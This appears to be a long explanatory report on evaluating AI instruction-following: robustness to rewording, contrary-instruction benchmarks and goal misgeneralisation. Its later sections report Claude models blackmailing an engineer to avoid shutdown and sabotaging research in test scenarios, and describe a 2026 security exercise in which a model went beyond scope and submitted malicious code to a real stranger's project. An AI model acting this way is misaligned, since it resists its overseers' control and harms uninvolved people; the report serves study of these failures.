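*R* = min(accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on original prompts, 1).

Comparing accuracy across wordings can miss failures caused by rewording if new successes offset them. Suppose an agent completes tasks 1 to 80 out of 100 in the original wording, and tasks 21 to 100 in a new wording. Its accuracy is 80 per cent both times, so *R* = 1, but it completes only 60 of the tasks in both wordings. A low *R* shows that rewording causes failures, but *R* can be high even when rewording causes many.

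Accuracy rose considerably over the two years that the models span, but overall reliability, an average of scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents that could do a task often did not succeed on every run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of attempting a task. Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. The newest models handled rephrasing modestly better.

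Reliability needs to be measured separately unless a model's accuracy is very high. Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy ensures reliability only at the limit of perfect accuracy, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. The inequality above shows that accuracy just short of perfect can be enough, because it guarantees reliability over *k* variants once the failure rate is much smaller than 1/*k*. If a model complies with 99.9 per cent of prompts, it must get through all ten variants of at least 99 per cent of the tasks, however its failures are spread. If it complies with 95 per cent, that share of tasks could be anywhere between 50 and 95 per cent.

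### Easy questions for the newest models

The leading models of late 2026 are close to that level on a single attempt at some easy tasks, but not yet on repeated attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four variants. On the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

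The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. On the strict measure they averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score. All five could solve every family when one success in several attempts was enough, so they had the ability but used it inconsistently. Their failures also cluster, because a model that was independently right 97 per cent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right, such as four attempts at each of four variants, only about 61 per cent of the time.

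These figures probably understate the models' reliability on everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues based each family on a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

The exam is also only partly a test of instruction-following. Thirteen of the 136 families contain strict prohibitions or formatting rules that go against what the model would naturally write. Misperceived images caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers. A model that miscounts the mugs has failed to comply, but the error is perceptual, and training the model to be more obedient would not fix it. Faisal also describes how some variants change the objects or the layout as well as the wording, so a family can include different questions with different answers. Its score therefore mixes conditions, much as reliable@10 does.

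### What a clean record rules out

A single genuine failure refutes a claim of safety within a stated range. If an evaluator says the file agent should cope with any ordinary rewording, and the agent deletes a new file after one such rewording, its compliance with that instruction is not safe.

Faulty tests can produce false failures, and strict scoring magnifies the problem. If 1 per cent of prompts, scattered at random, were impossible to satisfy, nearly 10 per cent of ten-prompt cases would contain at least one and be impossible to pass. Dong and colleagues cite GPT-5's results as evidence that most of their cases are sound. GPT-5 passed all ten prompts in 78.4 per cent of cases, so at most 21.6 per cent can contain an impossible one. This supports their claim but doesn't show how many of GPT-5's failures were caused by faulty prompts.

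No number of successes can prove safety in the same way, because the claim covers every situation in the range and the evaluator has tried only some. What successes can do is limit the failure rate. Suppose a system passes 300 independent trials, drawn at random from the range, without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives

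*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994.

If a model follows an instruction in all 300 trials, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. For *n* trials without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials. Even then, the model may still fail once in 2,000 requests, and that failure may occur in a case very similar to those in which it succeeded.

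The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but ten rewordings of one task are not. If the 300 trials consist of 30 tasks with ten rewordings each, and the system tends to pass or fail all ten together, the evaluator effectively has closer to 30 trials. The limit on the share of bad tasks is then about 9.5 per cent instead of 1. Systems made of several agents have a similar problem. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate failure rates would greatly underestimate the chance of a joint failure.

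The third assumption is that the trials come from the range the evaluator cares about. If all 300 requests gave the word limit in figures, they provide no evidence about limits spelled out in words, such as "at most fifty words". Language models often write the paraphrases for these tests, and these may be tidier than what hurried people type. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and documented evidence. They add that changing the model, its prompt or its tools can invalidate the old evidence. In the terms used here, such a change is a change of method.

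Training on similar prompts can also weaken the evidence from these tests. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on additional cousins of the IFEval prompts, after removing any that exactly matched the test, and its reliable@10 rose from 34.8 to more than 45 per cent. Training on general instructions instead lowered it slightly. The increase may mean that the model became more reliable in general, or only that it got better at prompts like these. To find out, a developer would need to test it on prompts from a different source.

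Testing usually can't prove safety, but it can if it covers every possible input and the program always gives the same output for the same input. For example, if an office form allows only four word limits and the office summarises only a fixed set of 50 articles, 200 trials cover every case. Consistent output is harder to guarantee than it sounds. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which removes deliberate randomness, and their agents still varied between runs. One possible cause is tiny rounding differences, which can depend on how busy a server is. An engineer can also prove safety from the code alone if the program cuts every summary off at the limit.

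### Passing all the variants or most of them

A test that requires success on every variant matches the strict versions of safety. An evaluator who prefers something like Pritchard's more tolerant version could require success on most variants.

The choice greatly affects how well a test separates models. Both models in the earlier example comply with 95 per cent of prompts. If passing nine variants out of ten is enough, the model with independent failures scores 91 per cent instead of 60, while the model with concentrated failures still scores 95, so the test barely separates them.

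Allowing one failure also keeps a single bad prompt from sinking a model's score, which matters when nobody has checked every prompt by hand. But the permitted failure may be the same one every time. Suppose one of the ten variants of each request writes its number as a word, and a model always fails that variant and passes the rest. The model would get full marks under the nine-out-of-ten rule while consistently failing a user who habitually writes "fifty" instead of "50".

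A mixed rule would be closer to Pritchard's own condition. An evaluator could require a model to pass every plain rewording but allow one or two failures among prompts with distractors or unusual tools. Someone would then have to decide in advance which variants are very close. A simpler option is to publish how many variants the model passed on each task, and which it failed, so readers can apply whichever rule suits their use.

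Whatever the scoring rule, a score means little unless readers know how many variants it is based on. As Dong and colleagues added rewordings, scores fell until each task had about 16. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini looked about equally reliable with a few rewordings, but GPT-4.1-mini scored higher when there were more.

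## Tests that change the instruction

An agent that always deletes files older than 30 days will pass every test in which the user asks for 30 days. To find out whether the number affects what the agent does, an evaluator can restore the folder, change "30" to "7" and run the agent again. This test works only if the folder contains files between 7 and 30 days old, because otherwise the same deletions satisfy both instructions.

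### Invariance tests, directional tests and contrast sets

Tests like this developed from work on programs that classify text. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that tests a language program as one would any other software, by comparing its outputs with the expected ones without examining its internals. In an invariance test, the output must stay the same when something that should not matter is changed. A directional expectation test changes something that should matter and specifies how the output may change in response.

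One of the programs they tested was Google's commercial tool for judging whether a text is positive or negative. The tool failed 20.8 per cent of the invariance tests that swapped one place name for another in tweets to airlines, a change that should make no difference. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive, but it raised the tool's score by more than 0.1 in 34.6 per cent of cases.

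That directional test is undemanding. A program that rated every tweet as neutral would pass both it and the invariance test, because its output never changes. Other directional tests in CheckList require a particular answer. For example, if a tester changes "Donald Trump" to "John Green" in only one of two questions, a program that detects duplicate questions must classify the pair as different. Two research models failed this test 35.1 and 30.1 per cent of the time. Of these designs, tests that require a particular answer come closest to strong sensitivity. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapted CheckList's perturbations to large language models.

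In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit existing test items just enough to change the right answer. They did this because most datasets contain accidental clues. In one collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear where the first sentence implies the second, so a model can score well by detecting those words. A small edit leaves such clues in place while changing the answer. One edit, for instance, changed "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency". The phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks" in the original sentence and to "demanded" in the edited one.

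Formally, a contrast set for an input *x* is a sample of inputs *x*′ with *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε, usually chosen so that the right answer differs. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets every item right, including the original. These are the scores, out of 100, for four of the ten datasets:

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
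| Checking a sentence against two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Answering questions about numbers in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Deciding which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last task had only two reasonable choices, so a consistency of 17.3 means that the model hardly ever changed its default choice for a pair of words when the phrase changed. The researchers also took four of the tests themselves and scored at most 6.8 points lower on the edited items, so greater difficulty does not explain most of the models' losses.

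Both methods change the text but keep the task the same. The instruction "Judge whether this review is positive" applies whether or not the review praises the film. Researchers could change the task itself only once a single model could carry out many tasks described in its prompt.

### Prompts that described the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested models on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text implies another. They wrote over 30 prompts. Some described the task properly, some described a different task, such as deciding whether a text was sports news, and some only added an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes. A model that used its prompt as an instruction should have done well at inference with the proper prompts and badly with the misleading ones.

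Models learned just as fast with irrelevant prompts as with proper ones, and often did as well with misleading ones. GPT-3, by far the largest model, showed no practical difference between the three kinds of prompt. T0++, a model trained on many tasks with written instructions, got 78 per cent of the inference questions right with a proper prompt, and did equally well when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatical. All the texts were grammatical, so if it had been judging grammar it would have given the same answer every time and scored 52.7 per cent.

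Most of these experiments also trained the models on 4 to 256 worked examples, or put some in the prompt, and the examples gave the right answers for inference. A person given a misleading question and 32 examples that contradicted it might sensibly follow the examples, so it is unclear whether the question or the examples counted as the instruction. The grammar result avoids this problem because T0++ saw no examples. Without examples, T0++ did score significantly higher with proper prompts than with each other kind, so its instructions had some effect.

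In a follow-up study, *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), Webson, Loo and colleagues gave the same kinds of prompt to people online and to newer models. For the misleading prompts, they chose texts on which the prompted task and inference had opposite answers. One passage explains that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe, and the prompt asks whether it shares many words with "A female rabbit is called a buck". The passage shares many words with that sentence but doesn't imply it. A person or model that answers "yes" is therefore comparing words, as the prompt asked, and one that answers "no" is doing inference.

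People mostly did the task in the prompt. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do inference even when the prompt asked for something else. GPT-4 behaved more like the people, but its results varied widely between prompts. When one prompt asked whether two texts had the same meaning, it did inference every time.

With irrelevant prompts, however, people also did the inference task. For example, when the prompt only added a remark about Middle English grammar, people scored 79 per cent and the four models scored between 67 and 83. Webson and Pavlick's results with irrelevant prompts are therefore much weaker evidence about instruction-following, because a remark about bonito flakes contains no instruction to follow, and only the misleading prompts contained a contrary instruction.

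Some recent models have the opposite fault. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) reports an experiment in which five models repaired code after being told what was wrong with it. Correct diagnoses led to the best repairs. Incorrect ones led to worse repairs than when the models looked for the fault themselves, even though the models overwhelmingly identified these diagnoses as wrong when asked. Their responses clearly depended on what they were told. But the user presumably wanted working code more than a repair in a particular place, so the models followed the narrower request at the expense of the broader one.

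### Models that can do the task but ignore the request

A wrong answer to a contrary instruction may mean only that the model found the task too hard. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, try to exclude this explanation by giving a model each question twice. The standard instruction asks for the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the sentiment of a text, or the answer to a sum. The contrary instruction asks for an incorrect option, the opposite sentiment, or twice the answer. If *y* is the correct answer to the original question, their failure rate is

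IFFR = *P*(response to the contrary instruction = *y* | response to the standard instruction = *y*).

The failure rate is calculated only over questions that the model can answer. Suppose one model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, and still gives the correct answer to 30 of those when told not to. Another answers only 30 correctly, and still gives the correct answer to all 30 when told not to. Both models fail to follow the instruction 30 times, but the failure rate is 50 per cent for the first and 100 per cent for the second.

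Farajidizaji and Raina tested Qwen3.5 models of several sizes, with three wordings of each instruction. On questions about a passage, the failure rate fell from 95.7 per cent for the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) to 4.2 per cent for the largest (27 billion). On a set of school science questions, it fell from 79.8 to 0.5 per cent. On one set of 180 arithmetic problems, however, the largest model reverted to the undoubled answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did, although it solved 97 per cent of the problems under the standard instruction. The smallest model solved under 9 per cent of them, so its failure rate there is based on about 16 questions.

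This measure tests sensitivity in the ordinary sense, because it counts only unchanged answers as failures. For multiple choice and sentiment that makes no difference, since any other permitted answer complies. But in arithmetic, a changed answer can still be wrong. If the original answer is 12 and the model is told to double it, an answer of 17 is wrong but does not count as a failure. Suppose two models can each solve 100 problems. When told to double the answers, the first gives 10 unchanged answers, 85 doubled ones and 5 others, while the second gives 10 unchanged, 40 doubled and 50 others. Both have a failure rate of 10 per cent on this measure.

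### Instructions that go against habit

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) is a more varied test of this kind. Developers fine-tune language models on examples of good responses, which are usually correct, tidy and well organised. Zhang and colleagues listed these conventions and wrote instructions that go against them. Experts wrote the first questions, language models generated more in the same style, and experts then reviewed them. The test has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. The scores below are for the English half.

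| Type | Questions | Example | o3 | Claude 4 Opus | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 90 | A multiple-choice question with no correct option | 56.7 | 29.6 | 17.8 |
| Intentional flaws | 86 | Put one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third | 88.4 | 83.7 | 38.0 |
| Code without comments | 198 | Write a database command with no explanatory notes | 82.9 | 80.1 | 72.0 |
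| Unusual formatting | 82 | Give ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs | 68.4 | 47.5 | 30.3 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 186 | Answer ten easy questions but get only five right | 78.9 | 90.3 | 0.0 |
| Instructional induction | 154 | A simple question in the form of a familiar maths problem | 70.6 | 61.9 | 39.0 |
| Changed instructions | 108 | Drop several earlier requests and answer only the last | 84.6 | 61.1 | 50.0 |
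| Counterfactual answers | 108 | Answer from a passage that contains a false statement | 82.1 | 85.2 | 61.7 |
| All types | 1,012 | | 75.7 | 67.2 | 34.4 |

Language models do the marking. Zhang and colleagues first checked a judge model against human experts and found it right 88 per cent of the time. They raised this to 98 per cent by choosing the best judge for each type of question, changing how the material was presented, and adding scoring rules and examples. With an error rate of 2 per cent, small gaps between models, such as that between o3 at 75.7 and GPT-5 at 73.7, mean little.

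The overall score also covers more than obedience, because only six of the eight item types contain explicit instructions. In one question-correction item, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must choose how many they make in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A good response points this out, although nobody has told the model to reject the options. One instructional-induction item gives the speeds of two runners on a 400-metre path and asks how far each has run by the end. A model that starts calculating has misread the question rather than disobeyed it.

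Models that do well on ordinary IFEval don't always do well on this benchmark. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the top of both, but Qwen3-235B-Instruct fell from fifth to fifteenth. Part of its success on IFEval may therefore come from default behavior that happens to match the instructions, although the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty and scoring.

Reasoning before answering helped overall. In English, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2, against 40.3 for the version without reasoning. When the model had to give wrong answers on purpose, the scores were 58.4 and 21.9. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a model the chance to reconsider its habits. But on question correction, the reasoning version scored 5.9, against 34.8 without reasoning, and the smaller Qwen3-30B showed the same reversal. In a response that illustrates how this can happen, Claude 4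 Opus correctly calculated that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, found no such option, and then chose 45 grams, arguing that it was a reasonable middle value.

Scores had risen only a little by mid-2026. ByteDance's research team, which helped create the benchmark, publishes results for its own models and for competitors. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports a top score of 80.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, with 80.3 for ByteDance's own model and 78.9 for GPT-5. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports 80.9 for Gemini 3 Flash, 72.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and only 72.3 for GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 got full marks on two sets of problems from a student mathematics competition. Two models appear on both cards, and each one's score differs by only about one point between them, so the decline from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 is probably real. Smaller models also beat larger ones from the same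 company. Neither greater ability nor a newer version seems to guarantee better compliance with unusual requests. Newer models have since replaced most of these and could score higher.

### How robustness can go too far

Developers who want a model to ignore irrelevant changes can train it to do so, but the training may also make it ignore changes that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated this with image classifiers. Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's label for an image and *O*(*x*) the label that people give it. Start with an image *x* that the classifier labels correctly, and change it slightly to *x*\*, so that ‖*x*\* − *x*‖ ≤ ε. Two things can go wrong:

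The classifier changes its label although people still see the same thing: *f*(*x*\*) ≠ *f*(*x*), while *O*(*x*\*) = *O*(*x*).

The classifier keeps its label although people now see something else: *f*(*x*\*) = *f*(*x*), while *O*(*x*\*) ≠ *O*(*x*).

Tramèr and colleagues call the first a sensitivity-based adversarial example and the second an invariance-based one. They use "sensitivity" to mean the fault of responding to changes that don't matter. In Nozick's sense of the word, the second error is a failure of sensitivity.

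The usual defence trains a classifier to give the same label to every image within a distance ε of each training image. Suppose a change of size 0.3 can turn a particular image of a 3 into a 5, while a different change of size 0.35 leaves it a 3. A classifier trained to ignore changes up to 0.25 may still mislabel the image after the harmless change. One that ignores changes up to 0.4 must still label the image a 3 after the change that makes it a 5. No choice of ε prevents both errors, because this measure of distance doesn't match what people see. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure that always matches is as hard as classifying the images perfectly.

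The researchers tested the argument on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, a program found a similar image of a different digit, rotated or shifted it slightly to improve the match, and altered the original to look more like it. No pixel could change by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Forty people labelled samples of the results. For 37 of the 100 images, at least 70 per cent agreed on a new digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, and this worked for 88 per cent of them.

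Another group had built a classifier and proved that, for 87 per cent of the MNIST test images, no change within this limit could make it change its label from the original, correct one. It kept the original label on 96 of the 100 images altered by the program, but agreed with what people now saw in only 63. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the label would stay the same even when the change to the image had made that label wrong.

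On the images that the program had successfully turned into other digits, a classifier with no defences gave the same label as people 51 per cent of the time, while five robust classifiers did so between 8 and 27 per cent of the time. Classifiers trained to ignore larger changes also did worse than those trained to ignore smaller ones, which is good evidence that the training caused the problem.

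Ordinary tests had missed this because MNIST contains only neat, centred digits. A crude feature such as the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 among these and persists through large changes to the image, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Rotating and shifting the training images made the classifiers rely less on such features, but those trained to ignore large changes still did worse than the undefended classifier.

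### Whether language models face the same trade-off

Webson and Pavlick found some sign of a similar effect. Training on hundreds of written prompts made T0 more accurate and less variable than T5, the model it was based on. But when both had worked examples to learn from, T0 was worse than a T5 of the same size at distinguishing proper instructions from misleading ones, and they describe it as "too robust". Fine-tuning on conventional responses may also have made Qwen3-235B-Instruct less responsive to unusual requests, which would explain its fall on Inverse IFEval.

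By contrast, Farajidizaji and Raina found that larger Qwen3.5 models were generally both better at the tasks and more likely to depart from them when told to. But comparing models by size does not test the effect of training for invariance. The closest parallel to the MNIST experiment would be to train copies of one language model to ignore larger and larger changes in wording and then give them contrary instructions, which none of these studies did.

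The cause of the trade-off in images suggests when to expect it in text. Training a model to respond the same way to two prompts does harm only when the prompts ask for different things. Suppose a developer generates rewordings automatically, and some of them change "at most 600 words" to "about 600 words". A model trained to treat the two as equivalent would learn to ignore the difference. The developer could reduce this risk by checking the rewordings and by adding contrary versions with their own correct responses, much like the reconfigured prompts in IFEval++. The problem should be easier to avoid in text than in images, because a language model can usually distinguish "at most" from "about", whereas pixel distances could not be used to distinguish a 3 from a 5.

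### Choosing a contrary instruction

Gardner and colleagues left the choice of edits to experts because they knew of no formula that measures the distance between texts well enough. They wanted small edits so that accidental clues would stay in place. Small edits to an instruction also leave fewer other explanations for a change in the response.

A small change of wording can produce a request that hardly anyone would make. "Choose an incorrect option" differs from "choose the correct option" by only a few letters, yet most people who ask a multiple-choice question want the right answer. Zhang and colleagues accept that their instructions need not be useful in themselves, and compare them to the questions in an IQ test. The closest situation in which a user gives a contrary instruction is more likely one where they want five recommendations instead of ten, or prose instead of a list. A model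 that can't answer wrongly on purpose may therefore still meet the definition of sensitivity for ordinary requests. A model that uses bullet points after a user has forbidden them is a clearer case of insensitivity, because users could easily make that request.

The new instruction must also require a different answer for the particular input. If an evaluator picks texts at random and the old and new tasks have the same yes-or-no answer for half of them, a model that ignores the change will still score 50 per cent. Webson and colleagues avoided this by using only texts for which the two tasks have opposite answers.

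Evaluators should check that a model can do the contrary task as well as the standard one. Someone who can solve a sum can usually double the result, so Farajidizaji and Raina lose little by checking only that the model can solve the sum. But placing one, two and three typos in successive sentences is a separate skill. Zhang and colleagues give some evidence that models can do their contrary tasks by sampling 32 responses to each question and keeping the best. Four of the five models tested this way scored close to 90 or higher. This shows that the models can produce compliant responses, but the test is generous. A model with an independent one-in-ten chance of complying on each attempt would succeed at least once in 32 attempts about 97 per cent of the time. If the judge wrongly passed 2 per cent of bad responses, also independently, even a model that never complied would appear to succeed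 on almost half the questions.

Finally, marking has to distinguish a response that ignored the instruction from one that attempted it and failed. When told to answer only one of five easy questions correctly, ByteDance's Doubao model got all five right, as it would have done without the instruction. When told to put three typos in its third sentence, Claude 4 Opus put in four. Inverse IFEval fails both responses, which is right when testing for strong sensitivity, but only the first is evidence that the instruction had no effect.

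*Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that IFEval can overestimate instruction-following because it checks only the form of a response. Even GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions, scores 19.72. For each contrary instruction, an evaluator could instead report how often the response stayed the same, changed and fully complied, or changed but was still wrong, and count refusals separately.

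## Systems that respond to something other than the instruction

An assistant that always replies in the language of the user's message will obey every request for a French answer, as long as the people asking for French also write in French. It responds to the language of the message, which merely accompanies the instruction. Its replies vary from user to user, so it isn't a default complier, which has a single fixed response.

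A contrary instruction may not reveal that an assistant is matching the language of the prompt rather than following the request. If testers change the whole prompt from "Répondez en français" to "Please answer in English", they change both the request and the language it is written in, so the assistant complies again.

| Message written in | Reply requested in | Reply | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
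| French | French | French | Yes |
| English | English | English | Yes |
| English | French | English | No |
| French | English | French | No |

If the developer trained and tested the assistant only on requests where the two languages match, its record would be perfect, and more tests of the same sort would add nothing. An assistant that follows the instruction and one that follows the language of the message would both pass every such test. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses change only when one of them made the result more likely than the other did:

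odds after *n* successes = odds before × (1 ÷ 1)ⁿ = odds before.

An English message that asks for a reply in French would show whether the system follows the request or just matches the language of the message, but such messages may be rare. If one request in 1,000 asks for a language other than its own and a tester draws 500 requests at random, the chance that none of them does so is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent.

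### The coin at the end of the level

The clearest early experiments on this problem used video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reward and then changed the game. They use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its developers rewarded, which can happen even when the reward is exactly right.

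In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. A program generated 100,000 training levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After 200 million steps of training, the agent reached the end competently. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

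This agent receives no instruction, so it is only an analogy for instruction-following, in which getting the coin stands for compliance. The agent's successes are safe if the only nearby situations are levels like those in training, but they are not sensitive, because the agent would have made the same run if the coin had been somewhere else.

The fault can be hard to see from the number of coins an agent collects, because a coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage may have come only from avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues similarly calculated how often their agent would have missed an invisible coin. It missed visible coins slightly less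 often, so the coin may have had some influence.

Moving the coin showed that the agent was not aiming for it, but did not show whether the agent was aiming to move right or to reach the wall at the end. To find out, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept moving right. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

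An agent can also miss the coin because it is lost or stuck, which is a failure of skill. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path an agent takes:

*p*(path, if goal-directed) = Σ *p*(path | goal) × prior(goal)

*p*(path, if not) = Σ *p*(path | policy) × prior(policy)

The first sum covers possible goals, and the second covers possible policies, which are arbitrary rules for reacting to what is in front of the agent. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new conditions and the first probability is higher on average. In a small grid world, paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for paths from a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random. The researchers admit that the calculation quickly becomes intractable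 in larger environments.

### Varying the coin in training

Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it, and more randomisation helped further. The effect is surprisingly large. If an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it about half the time, it would have lost reward in only about one training level in a hundred. That was apparently enough to change the agents' behaviour, perhaps because nothing else in training favoured one goal over the other.

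Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that agents learned to find the coin anywhere in a level even if they had trained with it only at varying positions in the rightmost 20 per cent.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a small region near the corner during training, the agents still used location as a guide. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes with the cheese in random places, but the region had to be quite large before they stopped relying on the corner. A developer therefore can't assume that some variety in the training data has broken the link between a feature and the goal.

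It is also hard to predict which feature a system will learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer substitutes that are simpler than the real goal or give more frequent feedback. In one of their games, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting keys was a good strategy. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

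In another experiment, the target in training was always a yellow diagonal line. The agent then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in its training determined whether colour or shape mattered. Many instructions leave similar gaps. If an office has only ever asked for "the monthly report" when it wanted the sales figures in a spreadsheet, an agent could have learned to deliver either sales figures or spreadsheets.

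### Training a language model on cases like the test

Language models also learn from data with accidental regularities. Nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour for its Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. The models behaved well in chat, but when they acted as agents in fictional scenarios, they sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to the gap in the training, which left the models to rely on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI.

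The researchers then compared ways of closing the gap in Claude Sonnet 4. Their tests gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Training data is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI declines the unethical option | 30 million | 15% |
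| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning added to the answers | 29 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of a wider range of conduct. In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it, so the data looked much less like the tests. But training on it matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did best overall in an older version of the audits. Released models showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such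 training.

A model that follows instructions in tests may therefore do so in few cases that don't resemble its training. If a developer trains a model on one kind of case, a good score on more cases of that kind is weak evidence about how it will behave in others. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes few faults and makes the rest harder to detect.

To produce the advice data, Kutasov and colleagues had a model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude more closely. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1, so the quality of the reasoning in the answers evidently mattered a great deal. The results therefore don't establish that training works better the less it resembles the test. The researchers also worked mainly with two sizes of Anthropic's own models, and they say that a score of zero on their tests does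 not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Their tests measure misconduct, which isn't always disobedience, since a model that blackmails an engineer may be pursuing the goal its instructions set.

Two smaller experiments come closer to separating good behaviour from the features that accompanied it in training. In one, a research sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a random name instead of Claude. An AI's name should have no bearing on whether it sabotages research, so some of the good behaviour depended on a feature that had accompanied it in training. But misbehaviour was still quite common under the name Claude, so the name was only part of the explanation.

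In the other experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools to their chat-based training, although no request required a tool. Behaviour on the agent tests then improved noticeably faster, probably because good behaviour was no longer associated with the absence of tools, just as moving a few coins broke the link between the coin and the right-hand wall.

### Replaying an incident with different facts

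The best recent evidence on whether a model responds to the right thing comes from a security exercise that went wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, while describing the people involved as "personas". AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

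Whether the scope of an exercise forbids an action depends on the facts. A maintainer invented for the exercise might be part of it, but a real stranger is not. A model following its instructions should therefore have changed course when it learned that the maintainer was real.

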